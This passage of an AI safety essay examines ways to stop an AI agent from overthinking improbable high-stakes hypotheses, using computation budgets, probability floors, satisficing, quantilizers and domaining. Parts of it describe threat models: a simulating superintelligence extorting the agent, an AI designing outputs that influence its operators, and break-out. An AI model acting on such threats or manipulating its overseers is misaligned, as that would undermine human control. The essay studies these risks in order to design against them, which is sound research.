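If the penalty for each computation is double the last, a thousandfold rise in the stakes justifies only about ten more computations. But the penalty restrains chemistry in the same way, and a system limited to thirty computations would be useless. Resetting the penalty for each question would help with chemistry but reward the system for splitting questions up. For example, if the penalty for the nth computation on a question is n, a question that takes 1,000 computations incurs a total penalty of 500,500, while splitting the same work into a hundred questions of ten computations each reduces the total to 5,500.

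Another reply to Yudkowsky proposed an agent that can earn only a limited number of points for its task but loses points, without limit, for the time it runs before shutting down. If it can earn at most 100 points and loses one per minute, it never has reason to start a plan that it expects to take more than 100 minutes. But the unlimited penalty makes the agent vulnerable to extortion. Someone simulating it could threaten to keep it running for 10^15 minutes, which would be far worse for it than failing at the task. Yudkowsky's list requires a limit on penalties for side effects for much the same reason, and the penalty for time needs a limit too.

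### Shares in proportion to credence

A penalty on thinking time discourages all long thought. Designers who want to limit only thought about improbable hypotheses can instead give each hypothesis a share of the available time in proportion to the agent's credence in it, or how probable the agent thinks it is. A well-studied model for this is Levin search, a method for finding a program that solves a given problem. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two algorithms, either of which might be faster. Running both at once, each at half speed, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

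Levin search extends this to all programs by giving each a fraction 2^−l of the time, where l is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 30-bit program about a billionth. *The New AI* describes a version that sets a time limit T and runs each program for at most its probability times T. If none solves the problem, the search doubles the limit and tries again, as in *Gigamachine* (2017). The total time is at most about 2^l times what the successful program needs alone, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps could take roughly a billion steps to find.

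If the solvent system divided its time in this way, a one-in-a-billion hypothesis would get a billionth of the time, whatever the stakes. Splitting the hypothesis into a million variants would not change the total, because the variants would share the original credence. This depends on the credences adding up correctly. A system that gave each newly imagined variant a credence of one in a billion, without lowering any other credence, would spend a tenth of its time on these variants once it had imagined a hundred million of them.

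A fixed share of computation grows with the total budget, so it doesn't cap the number of steps spent on a hypothesis. With a share of one billionth, the hypothesis gets 1,000 steps out of 10^12 and a billion out of 10^18. A faster successor would therefore spend far more steps on it, even though the share stayed the same. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* also points out that Levin search works only when the system can check a proposed solution quickly. The system has no quick way to check a claim about what a distant superintelligence wants, so the steps it spends on the question may produce no answer.

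Sampling gives a similar result by chance. Suppose the agent draws 1,000 possible worlds at random, in line with its beliefs, and compares its actions only in those worlds. A one-in-a-billion world then appears in about one decision in a million, so the agent almost always ignores it, even with no bound on its utilities. When the world does appear, it makes up a thousandth of the sample. With 10^15 at stake, it outweighs everything else and determines the agent's choice. The chance of this happening at least once in a million decisions is about 63%. An agent with enough computing power to draw a billion worlds would have about a 63% chance of including the rare world in each decision.

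Importance sampling, a common technique that can make estimates more accurate, would make this problem worse. It draws rare but consequential cases more often than their probability warrants and gives them less weight to compensate, so it would put the speculative hypothesis back into the sample because of its stakes. If the purpose is to leave out whatever a sample would probably miss, the agent can do that without relying on chance, by ignoring everything below a certain probability.

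### A probability floor

Another principle on Yudkowsky's list is that the AI's utilities should run from 0 to 1, with ordinary outcomes covering most of that range, and that the probabilities it considers should have a lower limit of, say, 0.0001%, or one in a million. If a possibility falls below the limit but its expected utility still seems to matter, the AI should throw an exception, which interrupts the program's normal run and passes control elsewhere, presumably to the operators. Yudkowsky considers it a worrying sign if the AI can't find an adequate solution without taking extremely improbable events into account.

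Unlike a bare time limit, the exception provides a rule for what to do about a hypothesis that the AI has stopped considering. It also means that anyone who can present the AI with a sufficiently lurid idea may be able to halt it. The bound on utility limits the damage from ignoring a single event to a millionth of the range, but a million ignored events could still add up to the whole range.

This makes the effect of a floor depend on how finely the system divides an idea. Suppose the floor is 10^-6 and the solvent system gives a credence of 10^-4 to the idea that someone has tampered with its readings. If it divides the idea into 1,000 equally likely variants, each has a credence of 10^-7, so the system ignores them all, although the idea as a whole is a hundred times above the floor. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) calls this the outcome individuation problem. The natural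 repair is to count outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to another. The 1,000 variants then count as one outcome if they would all do the same damage, but they stay separate if each would do slightly different damage. In an extreme case, a dart can land anywhere on a board and every point has a different utility. Each point has a probability of zero, so any floor eliminates every outcome.

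The size of the floor is also hard to justify. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed neglecting very small probabilities in the 18th century, in response to the St Petersburg gamble. Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who thinks each person's threshold is subjective, puts his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row. A reasoner using Buffon's threshold would ignore a one-in-a-billion threat, while one using Monton's would have to consider it.

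An agent with a floor may even choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse. Kosonen gives an example with an unrealistically high floor of 3%. Option A pays $10 with a probability of 50%, $100 with a probability of 1%, and otherwise nothing. Option B is identical except that in one case, with a probability of 1%, it pays $100 instead of $10. The agent ignores the $100 prizes and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. It then values A at $5.05 and B at $5.00, so it picks A. Using the ignored prizes to break ties doesn't help, because the agent already values A above B.

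Pruss (2022) suggests trimming extreme outcomes instead of ignoring improbable ones. The agent sets a cutoff at each end of the range of utilities, with only a small probability beyond it, and counts any utility past a cutoff as if it were at the cutoff. If the agent trims the worst one-in-a-million tail, a threat with a credence of 10^-4 still counts, however many variants it has, because their combined probability is much larger than the tail's. A one-in-a-billion threat lies entirely within the tail, so its loss counts only as much as that of the worst outcome outside the tail. Pruss also uses trimming to answer the objection that small probabilities add up over a very long life. However, Kosonen finds that a closely related method, which ignores the tails altogether, shares another weakness with ordinary floors.

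### Money pumps and replies to them

That weakness is exposure to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes the simplest case, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A.

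Kosonen shows how a trader can money-pump an agent that ignores small probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the agent ignores probabilities below 1% and has a ticket that pays $1,000 if an event with a probability of 1.5% occurs. If the event occurs, the trader will offer to exchange the $1,000 for an even chance of $3,000, and the agent will accept because $1,500 on average is better than $1,000. The agent can foresee this, so at the start it sees keeping the ticket as a 0.75% chance of $3,000, which it values at nothing. The trader now offers, for $1, an otherwise identical ticket with no later exchange. The agent pays, although it could have had the same prospects for free by refusing both offers.

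One reply Kosonen considers is that the agent could judge each offer as if no others would follow. It would then keep its dollar in this case, but it would lose a dollar if the trades ran the other way. Starting with the 0.75% chance of $3,000, it would pay to exchange that for the 1.5% chance of $1,000. If the event occurred, it would take the gamble after all and end up with its original prospects minus the fee.

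The agent could also resolve in advance to refuse the second offer and then do so. This defeats the pump, but sticking to a plan can have terrible results when the improbable outcome is a disaster. Suppose that after an event with a probability of 2%, the agent can either take nothing or accept a gamble with a 40% chance of disaster and a 60% chance of a trivial gain. Beforehand, the chance of disaster is 0.8%, which the agent ignores, so it plans to gamble. If the event then occurs, keeping to the plan means accepting a 40% chance of disaster for the chance of a trivial gain. Monton and Nicholas Smith, who also defends ignoring small probabilities, answered a related objection by proposing that agents evaluate similar choices together. Kosonen replies that this doesn't help against these pumps.

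Kosonen concludes that the money pumps greatly undermine ignoring small probabilities as a theory of rationality. They matter less if the floor is only an engineering rule. The trader has to know roughly where the floor is, find gambles that straddle it, and never charge more than the agent thinks its ticket is worth ($15 in the example). The trader might come back many times, but an agent with unbounded utilities and no floor can lose everything to Pascal's mugger. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists vulnerability to money pumps as an objection to fanaticism too.

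An agent can't escape all of these problems by refining the floor. *Bounding the Long Tail*, a single-author preprint by Razdan, recommends a floor below which AI agents treat probabilities as negligible, and claims that this floor never favors an option that is worse in some cases and better in none. Kosonen argues that an agent that ignores improbable outcomes can have this property only by violating continuity, another axiom of expected utility theory. Such an agent will pay a substantial sum to raise a chance from just below the floor to just above it, however small the increase.

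### Making hypotheses earn their influence

None of these limits depends on whether earlier thinking about a subject was useful. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that judges hypotheses by their track record. The agent faces an endless series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are procedures that recommend an option and estimate the reward. If a hypothesis keeps estimating a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent has to test it repeatedly by following its recommendations. The agent may continue to reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the estimates.

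The agent can meet this standard by running an auction before each choice. Each hypothesis has an account, and its bid is the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, then deducts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the reward received. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, but each hypothesis's cumulative allowance grows without limit, so the agent never permanently excludes a hypothesis.

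Suppose one hypothesis always correctly predicts a reward of 0.5. A speculative rival predicts a reward of 1, but following it yields nothing. The rival receives an allowance of 1/8 in the first round, 1/16 in the second, 1/24 in the third and so on. It wins only when it has accumulated more than 0.5, which happens at about rounds 31, 1,700, 94,000 and 5 million, so it misleads the agent four times in about five million rounds. Threats give a hypothesis no special advantage in this scheme, because its bid depends on the reward for following its own recommendation, not on how bad the alternatives are supposed to be.

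The scheme also deals with a version of Savage's problem about pi. Offered a choice between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of pi, the agent should learn to take the 0.6 without calculating the digit, provided that such digits are unpredictable with the computing power it has. But it may choose badly for a long time first, since the guarantees apply only in the limit. Judging the hypotheses takes somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses are allowed to use.

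The scheme's protection against speculative high-stakes hypotheses comes partly from its assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bounds utility, so no hypothesis can predict a reward of 10^15. Learning by trial is also dangerous when a trial can't be undone. If a hypothesis recommends that the solvent system rewrite its goals, even one test may do permanent harm. And because the agent learns only from the immediate reward, a punishment in the distant future never affects any hypothesis's record. That is useful when the threat is empty, but the agent would also fail to learn from a real one.

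### Who sets the budget

Someone still has to choose the allowance, floor or limit. The obvious method, picking whichever has the highest expected value over the situations the system might meet, makes the choice depend on the stakes again. In the earlier search example, every computation was worth running at S = 10^18. A budget of 2,000 computations is then better than 1,000, and 4,000 is better still, so designers who calculated this way would end up removing the limit.

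Working out the right budget also takes thought, which needs its own budget, and so on without end. Economists including Barton Lipman and John Conlisk have written about this regress. Russell and Subramanian note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computations itself takes time and is often harder than the original problem. In the simple choice behind Theorem 10, the time needed to find the optimal policy grows with the square of 1/c. Raising the stakes a thousandfold multiplies the limit on simulations by about a thousand and the work of planning them by up to a million.

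Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimizing the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the program that does best on a given machine across a range of situations. Such a program could include a fixed limit on how far a chess player looks ahead, even if the limit is wrong for some moves. The agent then doesn't have to work out how long to deliberate, because its designers have already done so.

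Oesterheld and colleagues object that bounded optimality moves the problem from the agent to its designer. Bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design, and the designer may run into the same paradoxes. Oesterheld and colleagues also hold that no theory could show how best to use a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours on a particular machine, for every problem.

Designers could set the budget from experience instead. If the solvent system's questions about what might spoil a plan rarely benefit from more than 500 computations, a budget of 1,000 seems ample. But that experience comes from questions with ordinary stakes, so it can't show that a speculative question deserves no more. Bounded optimality has the same problem, because a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^18 could dominate the average over all situations and so determine which program is best. The designers would have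 to leave such stakes out of their calculation, and they would need a reason that doesn't come from expected value.

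## Inquiry that stops when the answer is good enough

Satisficing curiosity ends an inquiry when the result meets a standard, however much computation that takes, whereas a budget ends it after a set amount of work regardless of the result.

Unlike a fixed budget, this approach may also provide a reason for stopping that doesn't come from expected value. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) imagines having to choose between fighting for a cause he believes in and staying with a family that needs him. He could invent probabilities and utilities and multiply them, but he sees no reason to trust the result when every number is a guess. Probabilities and utilities concerning a distant superintelligence are at least as doubtful.

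### Three standards for stopping

Schmidtz treats satisficing as a stopping rule and contrasts it with a subtle kind of optimizing, which also stops early, once looking further isn't worth the effort. The satisficer only has to judge the best option so far, but the subtle optimizer has to estimate the value of options it hasn't seen.

An inquiry can also aim at an answer instead of an option, so the solvent system can choose from three standards for stopping. It can stop when it is confident enough of the answer, when it expects too little gain from further thought, or when its plan has a high enough expected utility.

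Rising stakes affect these standards differently. In the earlier search example, the hypothesis has a probability of one in a billion, and each computation has one chance in 500 million of revealing the right response. Suppose the chemistry plan has an expected utility of 0.97 if the system leaves the hypothesis out. Under the hypothesis, either the right response brings a gain of S or failing to give it brings a loss of S. The table gives the expected number of computations.

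| The system stops when | S = 10^6 | S = 10^15 | S = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 95% sure of the right response | 500 million | 500 million | 500 million |
| The next computation would gain less than 1 on average | 0 | 0 | 500 million |
| Its plan is worth at least 0.95 (promised gain) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its plan is worth at least 0.95 (threatened loss) | 0 | 500 million | 500 million |

The confidence standard doesn't account for the stakes, so it can require enormous work on a trivial question if evidence is scarce. With two-to-one evidence, the system would reach 95% confidence after about 14 computations instead of 500 million. Schmidtz notes that one can combine stopping rules, and a confidence standard clearly needs to be paired with a budget.

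Whether the system investigates also depends on which question the standard applies to. When the question is whether the laboratory is a simulation run by a superintelligence, the system stops at once because it is already 99.9999999% confident that it isn't. It starts at only 50% on the question of what such a superintelligence would want, so it has to investigate. Designers who use this standard should therefore make the system settle whether a being exists before it investigates what the being wants.

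The stakes can still affect how much inquiry is done if the designers require more confidence on more serious matters, which seems sensible. When evidence is easy to get, the effect is mild. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) studies a learner that must find an option whose average reward exceeds a threshold. The learner's total shortfall grows in proportion to log(k/δ)/ε², where k is the number of options that qualify, δ is the tolerated chance of error, and ε is the margin by which the weakest qualifying option exceeds the threshold. If one option qualifies, tightening δ from one in 20 to one in a billion multiplies this figure by about seven, while halving the margin multiplies it by four.

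The expected-gain standard makes the stopping point fully sensitive to the stakes again, because the expected gain from a computation is proportional to S. The standard is the subtle optimizer's rule with a fixed threshold, so Schmidtz wouldn't call it satisficing.

Satisficing with a standard for the plan protects the system against Pascal's mugger, who offers a prize, but leaves it exposed to extortion. However large the promised prize, the chemistry plan's expected utility stays at 0.97, which is good enough, so the system ignores the offer and continues its work. A threat of losing 10^15 lowers the plan's expected utility by a million, so the plan fails the standard and the system has to look for a better one. A utility function that runs from 0 to 1 would remove this vulnerability.

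The protection against promises depends on the standard staying fixed. Schmidtz observes that people's standards tend to rise with their expectations. Someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may conclude that the original standard was too pessimistic and keep looking. A system that raised its standard when promised a prize of 10^18 would lose that protection.

### Why a goal that can be met still invites effort

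A goal with a clear finish is not enough to limit effort without a stopping rule, as LessWrong's *Mild optimization* explains. In its example, an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the AI is never certain that the first car is pink, and a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success has a higher expected utility than one with 0.999. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, the AI will prefer to do that.

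The same thing happens to thinking. Suppose the solvent system scores 1 for delivering a usable batch and 0 for failing. Raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains 0.0009, which justifies up to 900 computations if each subtracts 10^-6 from the score. If computation subtracts nothing, the system keeps computing for ever smaller gains. It first deals with ordinary causes of failure, such as a contaminated ingredient or a faulty valve. Once their combined probability is below one in a billion, the largest remaining risk is that the laboratory is a simulation. The system then has a reason to think about superintelligences, even though its score can never exceed 1.

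A threshold on expected utility removes this pressure. If any plan worth at least 0.95 will do, the system has no need to go from 0.999 to 0.9999. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also clears 0.95, so the rule permits extreme plans without requiring them. The system's choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. According to LessWrong, at many steps in a chain of thought, taking the highest-ranking solution is just as easy as taking a random good one. A satisficer might even delegate the whole task to a maximizer.

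The solvent system might model every conceivable threat before making the solvent. Even this extreme plan meets a satisficing threshold if the solvent still arrives, because a threshold on the result doesn't limit how much thinking goes into reaching it. Schmidtz distinguishes optimizing within a time limit, which restricts how much one will invest in a search, from satisficing, which restricts how much one insists on finding.

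### Stopping as a means and stopping as an end

Schmidtz defends satisficing only as a means to something else, because anyone who gives up a better outcome needs a reason to do so. A person's other goals can supply that reason. Doing as well as possible at one goal (a local optimum) can get in the way of making life as a whole go well (a global optimum). For example, someone who accepts a satisfactory house has more time for work and family.

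This makes the stakes crucial, as he says. The less a person cares about the difference between satisfactory toothpaste and the best toothpaste, the more reason there is to take the first satisfactory brand. The argument works well for most of the solvent system's questions, but it fails for a hypothesis with 10^18 at stake, since by the system's own figures it has no better use for the effort. The system also can't easily treat the hypothesis as a local matter. A superintelligence that controls everything would affect all of the system's goals at once, and Schmidtz holds that optimizing at the global level can't be a waste of time.

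He does allow for cases with no best place to stop. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Pollock, an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting one more day is always better. Someone who waits for the best day never drinks it. The immortal can reasonably settle on New Year's Eve, even though New Year's Day would be better, because choosing some day is better than waiting forever. For the same reason, an agent whose unbounded utilities leave it with no best point to stop thinking could set itself an arbitrary deadline. But when the stakes are finite, there usually is a best stopping point, however remote, and the argument doesn't justify stopping sooner.

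Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, considers agents for whom stopping at "good enough" is an end in itself. Such an agent knows all its options and how they rank, yet takes a lesser one solely because it wants a certain amount of some good and no more. Tucker uses the term motivated submaximization for accepting less for the sake of family, other people's rights or another goal, as Schmidtz's house-hunter does. He finds that nearly all published defenses of satisficing actually defend motivated submaximization.

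Schmidtz rejects satisficing as an end. If a seller who prefers more money receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same moment, the seller can't justify taking the lower one by saying that it is satisfactory, because the higher one is satisfactory too. Tucker replies that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. Under his principle of Asymmetry, if the lesser option isn't good enough, the advantage of the better one requires the agent to take it unless something else weighs against doing so. If the lesser option is good enough, that advantage makes it reasonable to take the better one, but the agent may decline it. He argues only that the debate is at a stalemate, since the main objections to satisficing fail but nobody has yet given a good argument for it.

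A solvent system that satisficed as an end could calculate that another billion computations would have positive expected value and still not run them. A system that satisfices only as a means has to reconsider whether to stop whenever the stakes rise, which is when its designers most want it to stop. But Asymmetry lets the agent forgo computation with positive expected value only while its situation is good enough. A threat can make the situation bad enough to remove that permission, so satisficing as an end is vulnerable to extortion in the same way as a threshold for the plan.

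### Choosing at random among the better options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimization that doesn't depend on a threshold for what is good enough. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an AI tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. Its designers care about avoiding a crash but left that out of the utility function, and a maximizer may find a plan that exploits the omission.

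Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source would take each action. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that takes a random action from the top fraction q of this distribution, ranked by expected utility. If there are 1,000 equally likely actions and q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks one of the best 100 at random, so each of those has a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/1,000.

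No option's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for any cost that is never negative. Then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, so E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution. This holds for every such cost, including ones the designers never thought of.

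The solvent system could use a quantilizer to decide what to think about. Suppose that in ordinary research, one choice in a million leads to the speculative hypothesis. With q = 0.1, the system turns to it at most once in 100,000 choices on average, or an expected 0.1 times at most in 10,000 choices. The stakes, S, affect only the ranking. At S = 10^18 the inquiry may rank first, which puts it in the top tenth and makes it ten times as likely to be chosen as in ordinary research. Raising S to 10^30 doesn't increase that probability further, whereas a maximizer would choose the inquiry every time.

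A smaller q gives a weaker guarantee. At q = 10^-6, the top fraction could contain only the speculative inquiry, and the system would behave like a maximizer. At q = 1, it imitates its source. According to LessWrong, a quantilizer may also fall short of good outcomes that are improbable under the status quo. If chemists ask some brilliant question once in a million choices, the 0.1-quantilizer will ask it at most once in 100,000.

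The approach depends on the base distribution. Carey argues for taking it from a human teacher because teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. Chemists rarely investigate distant superintelligences, so their choices make a promising base, but it is hard to measure how rarely they do so. If the records cover 100,000 choices and none concerns the hypothesis, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 100,000. The 0.1-quantilizer might then select it three times in 10,000 choices.

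A base distribution that the system generates itself could be far worse. If the system lists 1,000 chemical questions and a million variants of the simulation idea, and gives each item equal probability, 99.9% of the distribution is speculation. Ten times that probability is more than 100%, so a limit set there guarantees nothing.

A single inquiry can also run very long. Suppose a chemist who takes up the hypothesis does the equivalent of 1,000 computations on it. If chemists take it up in one choice out of a million, they average 0.001 computations per choice, so the quantilizer should average at most 0.01. But if the system runs 10^12 computations once it has picked the topic, its average can reach ten million. The guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that an option takes the same amount of computation whoever carries it out.

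The designers could let the quantilizer decide at regular intervals whether to continue, but the factor of 1/q then applies at every decision. Suppose the chemist continues half the time after each 1,000 computations, and so averages 2,000. Continuing then makes up half of the 0.1-quantilizer's base distribution at each decision. If continuing always ranks above stopping, it fills the whole top tenth, and the system never stops.

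A better approach is to quantilize once over complete lines of inquiry, including their lengths. The expected length is then at most ten times the chemist's. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations, so searching them all soon becomes impractical. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) models sequences of decisions as Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing in that setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization, though an AI's possible lines of thought would make an extremely large process of this kind.

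### Learning only what the decision needs

Machine learning researchers have studied satisficing as a way to reduce how much a learner needs to learn. Much of their work uses bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy reward. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, point out that finding the best option can take much more information than finding one that is nearly as good. They propose an algorithm that looks for a nearly optimal option instead.

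Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, set a fixed threshold τ. If option A_t, chosen at time t, has an average reward of r(A_t), the learner's satisficing regret is

Σ max{τ − r(A_t), 0}

A choice above the threshold τ adds nothing to the regret and can't make up for an earlier shortfall. The method, SELECT, first runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, then randomly picks one of the options it tried and tests it a set number of times. It stays with that option as long as a cautious estimate of the average reward remains above τ, and otherwise starts a longer round. If some option meets the threshold, the total expected regret stays below a constant, no matter how long the learner runs. A preliminary version of the work appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

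How the designers scale the rewards determines whether a rare, enormous loss would increase the amount of learning. Feng and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If the designers count any catastrophe as 0, a one-in-a-billion catastrophe lowers an option's average by at most a billionth and hardly matters. To represent a loss of 10^15 in full, they would have to compress all the rewards into that range, which shrinks the gap between a good option and the threshold τ. The number of trials needed to confirm that an option is good enough grows roughly with the inverse square of that gap, so a thousandfold larger loss would require about a million times as many trials. If the threat lowers every option's average below τ, SELECT keeps starting longer rounds.

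Feng and colleagues also offer a variant that makes very large total regret unlikely. It protects against bad luck in learning, so it doesn't change what is needed to handle a rare catastrophe among the rewards.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent choose its own standard. Their method uses rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much detail one can discard from a message while keeping it accurate enough. The agent picks a target action that minimizes

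bits of information needed + β × expected squared shortfall

The shortfall is the difference between the reward from the best action and the reward from the target. The designer sets β. When β is near zero, the agent acts almost at random, and when β is very large, it aims for the best action. In experiments with simple bandits, agents with some intermediate values of β found the best action sooner than a standard method that aimed for it from the start.

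Here a rare, enormous loss does raise the demand for learning, and squaring the shortfall makes the effect stronger. For the one-in-a-billion hypothesis, the second term is β × 10^-9 × S², so a thousandfold rise in S multiplies it by a million. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), which gives an earlier formulation, uses the shortfall without squaring it and looks for the least information that keeps the average shortfall below a limit D. With D = 0.01, the agent has to learn something about the hypothesis only once S exceeds 10^7.

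This demand has a ceiling. Arumugam and Van Roy show that, however large S becomes, the minimized sum never exceeds the information needed to identify the best action. For the hypothesis with two opposite variants, that is only about 3 × 10^-8 bits on average, because the best action is almost always to carry on with the chemistry. But the number of bits doesn't measure the work needed to obtain them. If the hypothesis is true, the right response is a single bit, and in the search example the system expects to run 500 million computations to find it.

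Aspiration-based designs avoid maximizing altogether. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* presents work from SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig announced in 2023. The agent aims to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, whereas an ordinary satisficer would accept any total at or above it. In one example, an agent can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which works two times in three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. If the target is an average of four, it can take public transport and buy six apples if it arrives. It can also walk, then buy three apples with a probability of two thirds and six otherwise.

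If its model of the world is correct, the agent can always hit a target between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. Many plans hit the same target, so the designers can choose among them for safety. They need to, because a plan can hit the target on average and still be dangerous. For example, an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate could get the right average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

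The basic design takes the agent's model of the world as given, so a possible rare, enormous loss gives the agent no reason to learn more, but it can still distort the plan. If the target quantity includes a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10^15 units, the expected total drops by a million, and the agent must make up a million units elsewhere or miss its target. A target that counted only apples would avoid this.

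*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several quantities at once, but its targets apply only to averages. If designers included computation, with a target of 1,000 steps for each task, a policy could meet that target with a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion steps if it otherwise ran for none.

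## Objectives confined to a domain, and topics excluded from thought

Budgets and stopping rules limit how long a system thinks, but designers can also limit what it thinks about. They could give the solvent system a goal that depends only on the solvent, restrict its searches to chemistry, or block a named topic such as distant superintelligences. Any of these would keep the system working on chemistry in an ordinary week, but a narrow goal does not by itself restrict what the system thinks about.

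### What a narrow goal leaves open

Suppose the solvent system has a domain-scoped objective that scores each batch between 0 and 1 for cost and purity, and subtracts 10^-6 for each computation. There is a 1% chance that a storm will cut the power and ruin the batch, a loss the system could avoid if it knew when the storm would arrive. The weather is not part of the goal, but a perfect forecast is worth up to 0.01, which could justify 10,000 computations. The system may have similar reasons to study its suppliers, the operators who could switch it off, and anyone who might be simulating the laboratory.

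A narrow goal removes some threats. A superintelligence can't influence this system by threatening people on another planet, so it has to threaten the solvent. But a one-in-a-billion threat to the solvent doesn't justify much thought because the score is bounded, not because the goal is narrow. If the system instead wants as many tonnes of cheap solvent as possible, and values a tonne as much as a computation, a one-in-a-billion threat to 10^18 tonnes could again justify up to a billion computations.

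The table compares the designs, assuming that each works perfectly and is the only restriction in place.

| Would the system think about | Goal limited to the solvent | Searches limited to chemistry | Block on distant superintelligences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm that may ruin the batch | Yes | No | Yes |
| A river that its waste may poison | Only if this affects the batch | No | Yes, if its goal covers the river |
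| A superintelligence that threatens the batch | Yes, if enough is at stake | No | No |
| A staged test that threatens the batch | Yes, if enough is at stake | No | Yes, if enough is at stake |

Limiting the searches excludes the most, including the storm and the river, which the company would want the system to consider. The block excludes the least but misses the staged test. Combining the designs helps because a system with a narrow goal has less to gain from working around a limit on its searches.

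### Domaining, whitelisting and behaviorism

Yudkowsky's 2022 list of design principles includes a limit on searches, which he calls domaining. The AI should work out only what it needs to understand its task, and it should preferably think about separate fields separately. He thinks many threats come from reasoning across fields. An AI that is designing a molecular tool, for example, shouldn't be reasoning about its operators at the same time. If it never combines the two subjects, it is unlikely to arrive at a tool whose design also influences the operators.

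Yudkowsky wants designers to set every boundary, whether inside the system or in the outside world, by whitelisting what is allowed instead of blacklisting what is not. A blacklist for the solvent system would need an entry for every variant of the simulation idea, including those nobody had thought of. A whitelist would include reaction rates, prices and safety data, and exclude everything else by default. A whitelist can also fail by omitting something the task needs, such as the weather. But that mistake loses a batch of solvent, while a gap in the blacklist could let in the hypothesis the designers were worried about.

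Yudkowsky's principle of behaviorism is that the AI shouldn't model other minds in enough detail to predict them accurately. His example is an AI that considers whether it is in a box built by hostile aliens, who will give it the worst possible reward unless it writes its solution in a way that influences its operators. Several of his other principles should each keep such thoughts from being fatal, but he thinks it better for the AI not to model minds at all. Avoiding such models would also prevent break-out, since an accurate model of a mind that breaks the principles must break them too.

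Confining the search does not solve the problem of the poisoned river. One partial remedy on Yudkowsky's list is to have a separate component check whether a finished plan has effects beyond its intended scope. This component answers only yes or no, and the planner never uses the answer to improve its plans. The component can therefore consider somewhat more of the world and use somewhat more computing power than the planner. It could still come across the simulation hypothesis while checking for distant effects, but it could do little in response beyond raising a false alarm.

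### The basement and the number 333

In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) had earlier considered blocking a topic outright. An AI with an epistemic exclusion doesn't model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or models it only with a restricted class of models that can't reach the best possible accuracy. If the exclusion is reflectively stable, the AI also doesn't want to model that part. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make an exclusion reflectively stable, and that there were obvious problems because most facts are linked to many others.

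One of his examples is an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. The basement affects the electricity bill, the smell in the hallway and what you buy at the hardware store. An AI under pressure to predict all of these would probably build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose.

His other example is a brilliant mathematician who must never know or care whether 333 is a prime number. Forbidding one fact means forbidding every short way of deriving it, including some ordinary arithmetic. The mathematician would have to forget casting out nines, at least whenever 333 came up. This check relies on the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so 333 is divisible by 9 and isn't prime. The mathematician would also have to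 avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, since the answer is 333, which shows that 3 is a factor.

Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion may not need to be so strict, because the system only has to be ignorant enough to satisfy the designers' reason for excluding the topic. The solvent system could safely believe that aliens probably exist somewhere, for instance, as long as it never works out what a particular alien would do. This makes the task look more feasible, but someone still has to determine how much the system can know before it becomes dangerous.

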